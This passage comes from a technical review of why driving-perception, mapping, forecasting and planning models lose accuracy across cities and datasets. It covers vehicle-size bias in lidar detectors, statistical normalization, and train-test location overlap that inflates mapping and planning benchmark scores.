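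- KITTI has about 14,000 labeled cars for training, and Waymo 4.7 million.

The drop in score between these two datasets doesn't show why the detector does worse, but changing its preset box size recovers much of the loss, so differences in vehicle size are probably a major cause.

Changing the lidar can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy, even on the same streets. Eskandar and colleagues trained nine detectors on KITTI's full 64-beam scans and tested them on scans with some beams removed. Going from 32 beams to 16 lowered AP for cars by 17 to 27 points, depending on the detector. nuScenes has a 32-beam lidar, so moving a detector from KITTI or Waymo to nuScenes halves the beams as well as changing the city. Lidars also differ in ways that removing beams doesn't reproduce. Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene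 Completion*, attribute poor transfer between datasets to each sensor's sampling pattern. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) notes that different sensor layouts produce distinct point clouds even in the same region.

Camera height causes a similar problem for online mapping. Suppose a model has learned to judge distance on flat ground from images taken 1.5 m above the road. On a car with its camera at 1.8 m, a lane marking 20 m ahead appears at the same angle as a marking 16.7 m ahead did in the training images. Unless the model also receives the camera's height, it will place the marking more than 3 m too close.

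Forecasting models don't use raw sensor data, but they inherit differences in how it was processed. Feng and colleagues list several. Argoverse 2 provides five seconds of past motion, nuScenes two, and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset only one. Map points are about 1 m apart in nuScenes and 0.5 m apart in Waymo's dataset. Companies also choose different cases to include. In about 24% of Waymo's cases, a simple extrapolation of the past path ends within 10 m of the true position, compared with about 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2. This difference could equally reflect the cities or how each company picked the vehicles to predict.

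Feng and colleagues cut all recordings to the same length and gave the maps the same point spacing. They suspected that differences in labeling noise remained, so they also compared cities within nuPlan. AutoBot's transfer gaps in brier-minFDE ranged from 1.0 to 3.7 between datasets, with equal amounts of training data from each, and from 0.5 to 2.5 between nuPlan cities. Changing the city within a dataset can therefore increase a forecaster's error as much as some changes of dataset do.

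### Three designs compared

The designs differ in how many other causes they rule out.

| Design | Example | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different datasets | KITTI and Waymo Open | The task | City, vehicles, sensors, labeling rules, amount of data |
| Different cities in one dataset | Boston and Singapore in nuScenes | Sensors, labeling rules | Driving side, traffic rules, streets, vehicles, habits |
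| Different districts of one city | One-North and Queenstown in Singapore | Also driving side, traffic rules and most of the vehicle fleet | Streets, buildings, traffic |

The second design is the best available for estimating the effect of a city as a whole. Several studies use it, although the standard nuScenes split trains and tests on both cities. *CityGen* (2026) trains models on Singapore and tests them on Boston. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tests a forecaster across nuScenes locations. Even with identical recording cars, a gap between Boston and Singapore can come from the driving side, the street layout, the local vehicles or any mixture of them.

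Even within one dataset, cities can differ in how much data they contribute. Boston accounts for 55% of the labeled nuScenes frames and Singapore for 45%. *CityGen* uses a model trained on both cities as its approximate upper bound, but that model has more than twice as much real training data as the one trained only on Singapore, so part of the performance gap may come from the amount of data. A model trained only on Boston, with a sample the same size as the Singapore training set, would give a cleaner in-city reference.

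Season and route can also differ. The nuScenes recordings span six months, so they can't cover a full year in Boston. The team planned routes through varied places, then hand-picked 1,000 interesting scenes, mostly at intersections, from 15 hours of driving. These choices make the dataset more useful for training, but the scenes are not a representative sample of either city. In nuPlan, according to Wang and colleagues, all the Singapore scenarios come from a single district, One-North, so nuPlan results for "Singapore", including AutoBot's, are for that district only.

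Comparing districts shows how much difference this could make. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained SparseDrive, a camera-based planner, on the Boston part of nuScenes and tested it in three districts of Singapore. Path error is the distance between the planned and recorded paths.

| Place | Path error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
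| Boston | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 0.51 |

The path error in Holland Village is about a quarter higher than in One-North, although the driving side, the traffic rules and the car are the same. The collision rates differ by a factor of five, but Holland Village has only about 4,000 labeled frames in all, so its rate corresponds to at most about 20 collisions. Without a model trained in each district, it is also unclear whether Holland Village is less like Boston or harder to drive in. A district comparison is also less reliable if training and test routes share streets, because the model may recognize places it has already seen.

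### Experiments that would separate the causes

Researchers can isolate the effect of the sensor by recording the same streets with two lidars. *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (2022), a Bosch study, used a dataset in which weather, light and location did not confound the comparison between lidars. It distinguishes between testing one network on data from both lidars and training a separate network on each lidar's data, then testing both networks on data from one lidar. The second comparison measures the transfer gap between lidars instead of cities.

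A fuller experiment would record two cities with both lidars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the transfer gap is 8 AP points when only the city changes, 10 when only the lidar changes and 25 when both change. The separate effects add up to 18 AP points, and the other 7 appear only when both change. This could happen if the new lidar returned fewer points per car, so that the detector relied more on the vehicle sizes it had learned in the old city. The share of the 25-point gap due to the city would then have no single correct value.

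Mirroring scenarios can partly isolate the effect of driving side. Wang and colleagues flipped the Singapore scenarios so that traffic kept to the right, then tested their Boston policy on them without retraining. Its success rate rose from 42.25% to 43.96%. The local policy scored 55.49% on the original scenarios, so flipping closed about 13% of the gap. Flipping the Boston scenarios for the Singapore policy closed about 8%. With 800 test scenarios per city, gains this small could be due to chance. Driving side doesn't appear to explain most of the gap for this policy, though it can still cause serious errors. In one example from the same study, a Boston policy steers into a head-on collision in Singapore.

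In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) also found that driving side need not be a major obstacle. They trained policies entirely in simulation, with a penalty for driving against a lane's direction, and the policies drove on the left without explicit supervision. These policies could read lane directions from a map, so the result may not carry over to a planner that has to infer them from camera images.

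Pairs of cities with the same driving side would provide another check. Wang and colleagues adapted their Boston policy to Pittsburgh by training it in simulation on the local map, and it improved about as much as it had in Singapore. They conclude that cities differ substantially even when the driving side is the same. But in Singapore the adapted policy did far better than a policy trained on local drivers, so the improvement reflects extra training as well as adaptation to the city. The Boston policy's transfer gap in Pittsburgh would be a direct test. The comparison also needs more left-driving cities, because with only Singapore, researchers can't separate the effect of driving on the left from everything else particular to that city.

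Better sampling would control for several of the remaining causes. Researchers could draw equal numbers of scenes from each city, matched for time of day, weather, traffic density and type of junction. They could then train a classifier to tell the two samples apart using those features. If it did much better than guessing, the matching would have failed. Wang and colleagues ran such a check on two random samples of Singapore scenarios, and their classifier did no better than guessing. Repeating the routes in another season would show how much the scores change when the city stays the same.

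To measure how labeling rules affect test results, annotators could relabel a few hundred scenes from each dataset under the other dataset's rules. Scoring the same predictions against both sets of labels would show how much of the performance loss comes from the rules used in testing. Measuring the rules' effect on training would require relabeling the training data as well.

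## Benchmarks that test on streets seen in training

Even within one dataset, a comparison between cities can mislead if the model trained in the test city has already seen the test streets. Its score then partly reflects memorized places, so the in-city reference is too high and the measured transfer gap is too large. This problem is clearest in online mapping, because a street's layout hardly changes between drives.

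### How splitting by time leaks the map

In nuScenes and Argoverse 2, each drive belongs entirely to the training, validation or test set. This suits object detection because the test set doesn't repeat vehicles in the same positions as in the training set. But the recording areas are small, about 5 km² for nuScenes and 17 km² for Argoverse 2, and the cars drove the same streets many times. A test drive may follow a street that a training drive covered a week earlier, with different traffic but the same lane lines, road edges and crossings.

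In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues measured the share of evaluation samples, each a single moment in a drive, that lie within 5 m of a training sample. It is 79.4% for validation and 85.5% for test on nuScenes, and 45.0% and 41.9% on Argoverse 2.

A mapping model can score well on streets from its training data in two ways. It can work out the road layout from the images, as intended, or it can memorize which map goes with a particular building and traffic sign and output that map when they reappear. Memorization fails on any street missing from the training data.

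Lilja and colleagues show a nuScenes validation sample in which a branch leads to a parallel road on the left but isn't visible in any camera image. MapTR, a model that draws map lines from the camera images of a single moment, drew the branch anyway. It also accurately drew the lane divider of the opposing road, although trucks and barriers stood in the way. When trained on data that excluded the area, the model drew neither. MapTR has no memory of earlier frames, so it most plausibly learned the side road from a training drive through the same place.

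A model can correctly predict a hidden line without having memorized it. Lilja and colleagues give an Argoverse 2 example in which a model could infer an invisible lane divider from the width of the road and consistent labeling.

### New streets and new cities

To measure the effect, Lilja and colleagues re-split both datasets by location. Their Near split tests on new streets in the same cities. They drew the regions by hand, put 70% of the samples in training and 15% each in validation and test, and gave every set a similar mix of residential, commercial and industrial areas. Only about 1% of the nuScenes evaluation samples still lie within 5 m of a training sample, and none of the Argoverse 2 evaluation samples do. The remaining overlap in nuScenes has little effect on the scores, which changed by at most half a point when every evaluation sample within 60 m of a training sample was left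 out.

In Argoverse 2, the Far splits test on cities that are not in the training data. The three versions test on Pittsburgh, on Miami, or on the other four cities together, and each trains on the remaining cities. In nuScenes, both versions train on Boston and part of Singapore, then test on another part of Singapore. One trains on Boston, Queenstown and Holland Village and tests on One-North. The other trains on Boston and One-North and tests on Queenstown and Holland Village.

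Mapping scores use average precision, counting a predicted line as correct if its Chamfer distance to the true line is within a threshold. This distance is roughly the average distance from points on one line to the nearest points on the other. The mean average precision (mAP) averages over thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m and over the three classes of map line. The table gives the mAP of MapTRv2, a camera-based successor to MapTR.

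| Dataset | Original split, validation | Original split, test | New streets, validation | New streets, test | New cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 61.5 | 72.7 | 26.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 67.7 | 65.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

With the test scores, the total loss on nuScenes divides into a part for new streets and a part for new cities:

$$\underbrace{72.7 - 21.4}_{51.3} = \underbrace{(72.7 - 26.2)}_{\text{new streets: } 46.5} + \underbrace{(26.2 - 21.4)}_{\text{new cities: } 4.8}$$

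About 91% of the loss on nuScenes therefore appears on new streets within the same cities. On Argoverse 2, new streets account for 10.1 of the 19.8 points lost, or 51%. Using validation scores instead gives 87% for nuScenes and 66% for Argoverse 2. The nuScenes share thus changes little with which scores are used, while the Argoverse 2 share ranges from half to two thirds.

The subtraction gives only a rough estimate, because each score comes from a separately trained model and a different set of streets, and some streets are harder to map than others. On the original nuScenes split, MapTRv2 scores 11.2 points higher on the test set than on the validation set, more than twice the 4.8 points attributed to new cities. The Far scores are also averages over two or three validation sets, because those splits have no separate test set.

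The 4.8 points probably understate the effect of a new city, because the nuScenes model has trained on another part of Singapore. A model that already scores only 26.2 also has few points left to lose. In relative terms, moving from new streets to new cities lowers scores by about 18% on both datasets, so the city may matter as much on nuScenes as on Argoverse 2.

Testing on streets seen in training makes the cross-city gap look larger. A researcher who used the published 72.7 as the in-city reference would report a transfer gap of 51.3 points, but the gap is only 4.8 points when the reference comes from unseen streets. Much of the apparent failure to transfer to a new city is therefore a failure to generalize to unseen streets, even within the same city.

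### More frames, more streets and changed conclusions

A second experiment supports the explanation that MapTRv2 memorizes streets. Training on nuScenes normally uses two frames per second, because only those frames have object labels. Map labels need only the car's position, so Lilja and colleagues could train on four times as many frames from the same drives, with about the same number of training steps. Argoverse 2 is already densely sampled, so they kept every fourth frame to make the sparse version. The table shows test mAP.

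| Training data | Original split | New streets |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, sparse | 72.7 | 26.2 |
| nuScenes, dense | 87.5 | 26.9 |
| Argoverse 2, sparse | 60.6 | 52.6 |
| Argoverse 2, dense | 65.3 | 55.2 |

The gain was even larger on the original nuScenes validation set, at 24.9 points, but never exceeded 0.7 points on new streets. The extra frames from dense sampling mostly helped the model recognize streets it had seen in training. On Argoverse 2, however, they also helped on new streets.

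Adding new streets to the training set improved MapTRv2 more than adding frames from the same streets. When Lilja and colleagues moved the Near validation streets into the nuScenes training set, which made it about a fifth larger, the model's test score rose by 2.5 points, from 26.2 to 28.7. Using four times as many frames from the old streets had raised the score by 0.7 points.

Some design choices also looked less useful on new streets. MapTRv2 has three auxiliary training tasks, such as estimating depth in the images. On the original nuScenes split, depth training alone raised the validation score by 3.2 points, and all three tasks together raised it by 4.9. On new streets, the gains were 0.6 and 1.4. MapTR found that a method called GKT was the best way to convert image features into a top-down view, but on the new nuScenes streets GKT scored lowest of the three methods that Lilja and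 colleagues tried, with 19.0 against 20.6 and 21.0. GKT was slightly ahead on Argoverse 2, so the differences are too small to tell which method is best.

Earlier work had reported that having a mapping model also estimate its own uncertainty barely reduced its accuracy on the original nuScenes split. In *MapLightning*, Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that doing so lowered accuracy on the Near split by 6.8 points for MapTR, 8.7 for MapTRv2 and 15.2 for StreamMapNet, which carries information over from earlier frames.

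The methods mostly kept their ranking when tested on unfamiliar streets. On the nuScenes test set, the four main camera models rank in the same order on both splits, with StreamMapNet first, then MapTRv2, MapTR and the older VectorMapNet. On Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 stays first, but MapTR and StreamMapNet swap places. In new Argoverse 2 cities, StreamMapNet moves ahead of MapTRv2, by 46.6 to 45.5. The original benchmarks were therefore a fair guide to which model was better, even though they poorly predicted how well any of them would work on an unfamiliar street.

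### Memorized places and unfamiliar road shapes

Models may do worse on streets far from any training drive partly because the road layouts there are unlike any in the training data, and not only because the models memorized the places they trained on. On the original nuScenes split, *Failure Modes for Deep Learning–Based Online Mapping* (Hubbertz, Han and Meisen, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between a validation sample's distance from the training data and the unfamiliarity of its road layout.

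To separate them, Hubbertz and colleagues pair validation samples near the training data with distant samples whose layouts are about equally familiar. They then compare the median error in the shape of the predicted lines:

$$O_{\text{loc}} = \frac{M_{\text{far}} - M_{\text{close}}}{M_{\text{close}}}$$

If the median error were 0.5 m for the near samples and 0.8 m for the distant ones, the score would be 0.6, meaning that the median error is 60% larger at places absent from the training data. A second score uses only distant samples and measures how quickly the error grows as layouts become less similar to those in the training set. Removing training samples with redundant layouts improved performance, which fits the finding that extra frames from the same nuScenes streets add little.

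A model that relies on memorized places loses that advantage on any new street, so the loss is the same in another city as in the next neighborhood. But unfamiliar layouts may be much more common in another city, so a model that handles them poorly may do worse there.

### Earlier splits and current scores

In 2020, before Lilja and colleagues, Roddick and Cipolla divided nuScenes by location. They used large and visually similar neighborhoods, which limited the variety within each set. *StreamMapNet* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adopted that split for nuScenes and drew a new one for Argoverse 2. Under the location-based split of nuScenes, StreamMapNet's score fell from 62.9 to 33.9 and MapTR's from 48.7 to 20.9.

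Yuan and colleagues measured overlap by area, counting all ground within 30 m of the car. They found that the training data covers 85% of the validation area in the original nuScenes split and 11% in Roddick and Cipolla's. The figure for Argoverse 2 fell from 54% to zero. Zheng and colleagues applied the 5 m rule to the same nuScenes splits and found 2.1% overlap in Roddick and Cipolla's and 0.9% in the Near validation set. The area measure gives a higher figure because two drives on neighboring streets can cover some of the same ground without passing within 5 m of each other.

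The next table shows the validation mAP that Zheng and colleagues report. "StreamMapNet split" refers to Roddick and Cipolla's split for nuScenes and to Yuan and colleagues' own split for Argoverse 2. MapTracker and MapLightning are newer models that also use earlier frames.

| Model | nuScenes, original | nuScenes, StreamMapNet split | nuScenes, Near | Argoverse 2, original | Argoverse 2, StreamMapNet split | Argoverse 2, Near |
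|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamMapNet | 63.4 | 33.9 | 26.1 | 70.3 | 58.1 | 50.7 |
| MapTracker | 76.1 | 40.3 | 27.5 | 76.9 | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| MapLightning | 77.7 | 45.8 | 35.3 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 63.3 |

Newer models map unseen streets better, and the original split understates the improvement. MapLightning leads MapTracker by 1.6 points on the original nuScenes split but by 7.8 on the Near split. MapLightning still scores less than half as high on unseen nuScenes streets as it does on the original split.

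Scores from different location-based splits aren't interchangeable. MapLightning scores 10.5 points higher on the StreamMapNet split of nuScenes than on the Near split. The splits' leftover overlap differs by about 1% of the samples, far too little to explain the gap in scores. The test streets probably differ in difficulty, or resemble the training streets to different degrees.

Adding satellite images raises the scores further. *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines them with images from the car's cameras and reaches 54.9 mAP on Roddick and Cipolla's split, where the camera-only MapTracker scores 40.3. A version of ReSMap that scores 47.3 still scores 40.1 with all six cameras blanked out, which suggests that much of its accuracy comes from the satellite image. Satellite images could help in a new city because a developer can obtain them before any car has driven there.

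Such models can also gain more from leakage, because the aerial image of a place is identical in training and testing. *AerialFusionMapNet* (Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues, 2026) divided the original nuScenes validation set by how much of each scene the training data covers. Its model scored 87.2 on scenes mostly inside the training area and 54.0 on those mostly outside it. Only 283 of the 6,019 samples were mostly outside, so the overall score of 84.4 barely reflects them. The same trained model produced both scores, so differences in training can't explain the gap, as they could when comparing splits, though the outside scenes may still have been harder. A separate model trained and tested on Roddick and Cipolla's split scored 54.7, close to the result for the outside scenes.

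These splits have been slow to replace the original ones. *Polymap* (2025) notes that most existing mapping methods still use the original nuScenes split. Public maps are another obstacle. Yuan and colleagues left out a test set, arguing that nobody can build a fair one when the true maps of every street can be downloaded. For KITScenes, Schwarzkopf and colleagues solved this by cutting a 60 m by 60 m square out of the released maps around every test position and keeping training drives at least 50 m away.

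### Detection, segmentation and forecasting

Overlap should matter less for detecting vehicles and pedestrians, because they move between visits. Yuan and colleagues make this argument, and Zheng and colleagues keep the original nuScenes split in their detection tests for the same reason. The argument is weaker for fixed objects such as buildings. In *BhopalMLS* (2026), a lidar dataset for segmenting street scenes in an Indian city, 35.0% of the test route lies within 5 m of a training route, and about half of the area seen in testing also appears in training.

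Shared locations can also inflate detection scores when part of the detector learns about fixed surroundings. Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues studied this in *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?* (2020). Pseudo-lidar methods estimate the depth of every pixel in a camera image, turn the result into a point cloud and run a detector on that. On KITTI, this setup was flawed because the images used to train the depth network overlapped with the detector's validation set. They retrained the depth network without any image taken within 200 m of the detection data, but this didn't remove the bias. Validation scores still exceeded test scores by up to 10 AP, compared with 3 to 5 AP for methods that use the image directly.

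The evidence for forecasting is indirect. A forecaster that receives a finished lane map gains less from memorizing the road, although it could still learn which way cars usually turn at a particular junction. If the map comes from an online mapping model, an inflated map score could also make the forecasts look better. Zheng and colleagues trained the same type of forecaster on maps from two models, using the Near split of nuScenes. The more accurate maps (32.4 mAP, compared with 18.0) reduced minADE from 0.435 to 0.406 m, or about 7%. Even a large error in map accuracy may therefore have only a modest effect on forecasts.

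### Planning

Camera-based planners benefit from familiar streets. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) studied NAVSIM, a planning benchmark made from nuPlan recordings, in which 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. NAVSIM scores each planned path out of 100, accounting for collisions, leaving the road, near misses and progress. Poh and colleagues created a second split with only 0.2% overlap, trained a version of each planner on each split, and compared the results on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set.

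| Planner | Trained on original split | Trained on disjoint split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion and cannot recognize a place, so its 1.5-point loss gives a rough idea of the effect of changing the training data alone. The other planners lost more, mostly at places where a training drive from the original split had passed in the same direction. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere.

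Scoring both versions on the same scenes changed the result substantially. When Poh and colleagues scored each version on its own test set, as a benchmark would, Latent TransFuser lost only 0.3 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3. The mapping comparison between the original and Near splits is also weakened by using different test sets, but its nuScenes losses are so large that differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain them.

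Poh and colleagues also measured the side-road effect. DiffusionDrive predicts a map as well as a path. After training on the original split, its IoU for road surface was 0.65 where the road was hidden from the sensors and 0.66 where it was visible. After training on the disjoint split, it was 0.48 where hidden and 0.54 where visible. Removing the map task from training left the planning loss almost unchanged, so the planner can memorize places without map labels. The ranking of the four planners stayed the same, but DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3 points.

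Löwens and colleagues had earlier concluded that memorized locations were unlikely to explain planning performance. They removed Pittsburgh from NAVSIM's training data and found no drop for DrivoR on a benchmark that partly uses artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and tested on the original recordings, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. The two experiments used different planners and different images, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Removing a whole city also removes examples of its road layouts and traffic, and even Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so memorized streets probably account for only part of the 11-point drop.

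## Vehicle size and the failure of lidar detectors abroad

Memorizing streets affects lidar detection less than mapping, but a detector learns the typical size of the cars in its training data and still predicts that size in other countries.

Lidar rarely reaches the far side of a car, but training penalizes errors in the full bounding box, so the detector learns to fill in the hidden part with dimensions that are usually right where it was trained. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen et al., 2020) points out that a detector trained in Germany is therefore unlikely to correctly box a Ford F-Series truck more than five meters long.

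Even average cars differ enough to cause failures. Wang and colleagues give the mean labeled car as 3.89 m long, 1.62 m wide and 1.53 m high in KITTI, and 4.80 m, 2.11 m and 1.79 m in Waymo Open. If a detector places a box of KITTI's average size squarely inside an average Waymo car, the IoU is the ratio of the two volumes:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{3.89 \times 1.62 \times 1.53}{4.80 \times 2.11 \times 1.79} = \frac{9.64}{18.13} = 0.53$$

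At the usual threshold of 0.7, this counts as a false detection and a missed car, although the position is right.

### Five datasets and two detectors

Wang and colleagues converted KITTI, Argoverse, nuScenes, Lyft and Waymo Open to a common format and trained a separate detector on each. They used two designs: PointRCNN, which processes individual lidar points, and PIXOR, which first sorts the points into a grid. The table gives PointRCNN's 3D AP at IoU 0.7 for cars in the moderate category, which covers those within 70 m that are at most lightly hidden.

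| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 68.9 | 22.3 | 8.3 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Argoverse | 31.4 | 44.2 | 11.8 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
| nuScenes | 10.7 | 17.1 | 21.2 | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| Lyft | 34.3 | 35.3 | 12.3 | 65.5 | 53.2 |
| Waymo | 13.2 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 53.8 | 67.9 |

On Waymo, the detector trained on KITTI scores 12.3 and the one trained on Waymo scores 67.9, a transfer gap of 55.6 points. (The paper's text compares 11.9 with 85.3, but its table lists those figures under easy cars.) The detector trained on Waymo has almost the same gap on KITTI, 55.7 points. The gaps between Lyft and Waymo, both recorded in the United States, are only 14.7 points on Waymo and 11.7 on Lyft. PIXOR, which Wang and colleagues scored only on overlap seen from above, fails similarly, scoring 23.4 on Waymo after training on KITTI and 76.4 after training on Waymo.

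### Cars found but badly boxed

A detector can fail at IoU 0.7 because it misses a car or because it finds the car but draws a poor box. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold, using KITTI as the test set. Scores rose immediately and leveled off below 0.4. At that point, detectors trained on the other four datasets did about as well as those trained on KITTI, which showed that they had found the cars but drawn poor boxes.

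Wang and colleagues next isolated the effect of size. For every detection that overlapped a real car with an IoU above 0.2, they replaced the predicted length, width and height with the car's true dimensions, leaving the box's position and heading unchanged. The KITTI detector's score on Waymo rose from 12.3 to 63.0.

That is 91% of the original gap, but this figure overstates the effect a little because the local detector also gets sizes wrong. The same substitution raises its score from 67.9 to 74.4. With true sizes for both detectors, the gap is 11.4 points, so correcting the sizes removes about 79% of the original gap.

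### Statistical normalization

A developer entering a new country doesn't know each car's true size but may know the average. Statistical normalization uses that average to alter the source data:

1. Subtract the mean source size from the mean target size. From KITTI to Waymo, the difference is 0.91 m in length, 0.49 m in width and 0.26 m in height.
2. Add this difference to every labeled car in the source data. A KITTI car measuring 4.20 by 1.70 by 1.50 m becomes 5.11 by 2.19 by 1.76 m.
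3. Stretch the lidar points inside the box to match. Lengths in this car grow by a factor of 5.11/4.20, or 1.22, so a point 2.00 m ahead of the center moves to 2.43 m. Widths grow by a factor of 1.29.
4. Put the stretched points back into the scene and fine-tune the trained detector on the altered recordings.

The method needs only three averages for the target city, not recordings. Wang and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. Output transformation skips the retraining and adds the mean difference to each predicted box. Few-shot fine-tuning continues training on ten labeled scenes from the target dataset. The table shows 3D AP at the moderate difficulty level, with few-shot results averaged over five rounds.

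| Transfer | Unadapted | Output transformation | Statistical normalization | Ten labeled scenes | In-city reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI to Waymo | 12.3 | 13.1 | 49.4 | 55.3 | 67.9 |
| KITTI to Lyft | 33.7 | 17.8 | 53.1 | 53.4 | 65.5 |
| KITTI to Argoverse | 22.3 | 7.9 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 44.2 |
| KITTI to nuScenes | 8.3 | 6.8 | 16.4 | 12.5 | 21.2 |
| Waymo to KITTI | 13.2 | 3.7 | 47.1 | 51.8 | 68.9 |

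Statistical normalization closes 67% of the gap in the transfer from KITTI to Waymo, and using ten labeled scenes closes 77%. The two methods have almost the same average gain over the four transfers from KITTI, at 20.1 and 20.5 points.

Output transformation fails because it corrects an error that the detector has already partly corrected. The visible points carry some information about size, so a KITTI detector predicts somewhat larger boxes for American cars. If it predicts 4.60 m for a car that is 4.80 m long, adding 0.91 m increases the error from 0.20 m to 0.71 m. The added error seems to be mostly vertical. Output transformation raised the KITTI detector's bird's-eye-view score on Waymo, which ignores height, from 43.9 to 69.1, but barely changed its 3D score. Statistical normalization avoids this problem because it changes the points and labels together, and the detector relearns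 how they relate.

Ten labeled scenes also contain information about the new lidar and labeling rules, so the few-shot result doesn't show that vehicle size was the problem. Still, a developer may need to label only a few scenes. After finetuning on 20 labeled KITTI scenes, the Lyft and Waymo detectors matched one trained from scratch on 500. *Finetuning Pre-trained Model with Limited Data for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) uses about 100 target frames and adds penalties that keep the detector's internal features close to those of the original to prevent overfitting.

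Average sizes can help with objects other than cars. In *Investigating Domain Gaps for Indoor 3D Object Detection* (2025), giving a detector the target dataset's mean object sizes improved its scores on every benchmark.

### Real cars and labeled boxes

Wang and colleagues suggested that developers could get average vehicle sizes from registration offices or sales data. They tested this with four years of sales figures for Germany and the United States, but it worked less well than in their main result. The table compares sizes from the sales figures with those of the labeled boxes, in meters.

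| Measurement | Germany | United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of labeled boxes (KITTI, Waymo) | 3.89 | 4.80 | 0.91 |
| Length of cars sold | 4.40 | 5.15 | 0.75 |
| Width of labeled boxes | 1.62 | 2.11 | 0.49 |
| Width of cars sold | 1.79 | 1.93 | 0.14 |
| Height of labeled boxes | 1.53 | 1.79 | 0.26 |
| Height of cars sold | 1.49 | 1.75 | 0.26 |

Wang and colleagues found that normalization with sales figures raised the KITTI detector's score on Waymo only to 22.9, less than half the score with dataset averages. The sales figures worked much better on Lyft, where the detector scored 47.6, compared with 53.1 with dataset averages. Lyft's boxes average 1.91 m in width, close to the American sales figure, whereas Waymo's are 0.18 m wider than the cars sold.

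The sales figures therefore don't account for about 0.35 m of the 0.49 m difference in width between KITTI and Waymo. Some of it may be due to KITTI's age, since it was recorded in 2011, and to Waymo's vehicle class, which includes trucks and buses. Labeling rules could also contribute. Wang and colleagues found that most boxes fit tightly around the lidar points and attributed the differences to the cars themselves, but *MDT3D* notes that annotation methods can also change box sizes. KITTI's cyclist boxes include the rider, while those in ONCE, a Chinese dataset, cover only the bicycle.

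The errors in width are also hard to explain by the car's hidden far side. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, scored each dimension separately, requiring an overlap of 0.85. PV-RCNN, a detector trained on Waymo, scored 54.2 for length on KITTI but only 13.3 for width, although a lidar behind a car can measure its full width. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because Waymo's boxes are 30% wider than KITTI's but only 23% longer, and the absolute errors were similar in both dimensions. Still, the detector was evidently reproducing Waymo widths even where the lidar points indicated a narrower car. This would be expected if some of the extra width comes from how annotators draw boxes, since lidar points contain no information about labeling rules.

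### Where size explains little

Wang and colleagues concluded that car size explains most of the performance loss between datasets. Their complete results support this for some dataset pairs but not others. The next table shows the transfer gap before and after both the transferred and local detectors receive true car sizes.

| Transfer | Gap | Gap with true sizes | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
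| KITTI to Waymo | 55.6 | 11.4 | 79% |
| Waymo to KITTI | 55.7 | 12.0 | 78% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 58.2 | 25.3 | 57% |
| KITTI to nuScenes | 12.9 | 7.2 | 44% |
| Lyft to KITTI | 34.6 | 23.2 | 33% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7% |

Vehicle size explains almost none of the Waymo detector's failure on nuScenes. The average cars in the two datasets differ by only 3% in length and 8% in width, but Waymo records about ten times as many lidar points per car. Statistical normalization lowered the Waymo detector's score on nuScenes from 13.7 to 11.5. Sparse data also limits the detector trained on nuScenes, which scores only 21.2, so the small gap between the two detectors doesn't mean that transfer works well. *AutoExpert* (2025) likewise found that a detector trained on Argoverse 2 did poorly on nuScenes, and attributed this to the different lidars.

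The number of lidar points can also change how much the size difference matters. Cars in Argoverse and nuScenes are almost the same size on average, but on KITTI the detector trained on Argoverse scores 31.4 and the one trained on nuScenes scores 10.7. When given the cars' true sizes, they score 51.0 and 47.3. The nuScenes detector therefore locates cars nearly as well but estimates their sizes much less accurately, perhaps because training on sparse points made it rely more on typical sizes.

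PIXOR was also sensitive to the number of points. Resampling every scene to a fixed number of points raised the Waymo-trained PIXOR's score on KITTI from 10.0 to 23.8, but lowered the KITTI-trained PIXOR's score on Waymo from 23.4 to 14.8.

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the dataset from a single car's lidar points, and it was right at least 97% of the time for every dataset. A classifier given only box dimensions recognized KITTI 82% of the time but confused the American datasets with one another. Lidar points therefore distinguished the datasets better than box size did, but the true-size test shows that box size did more harm to detection between KITTI and Waymo.

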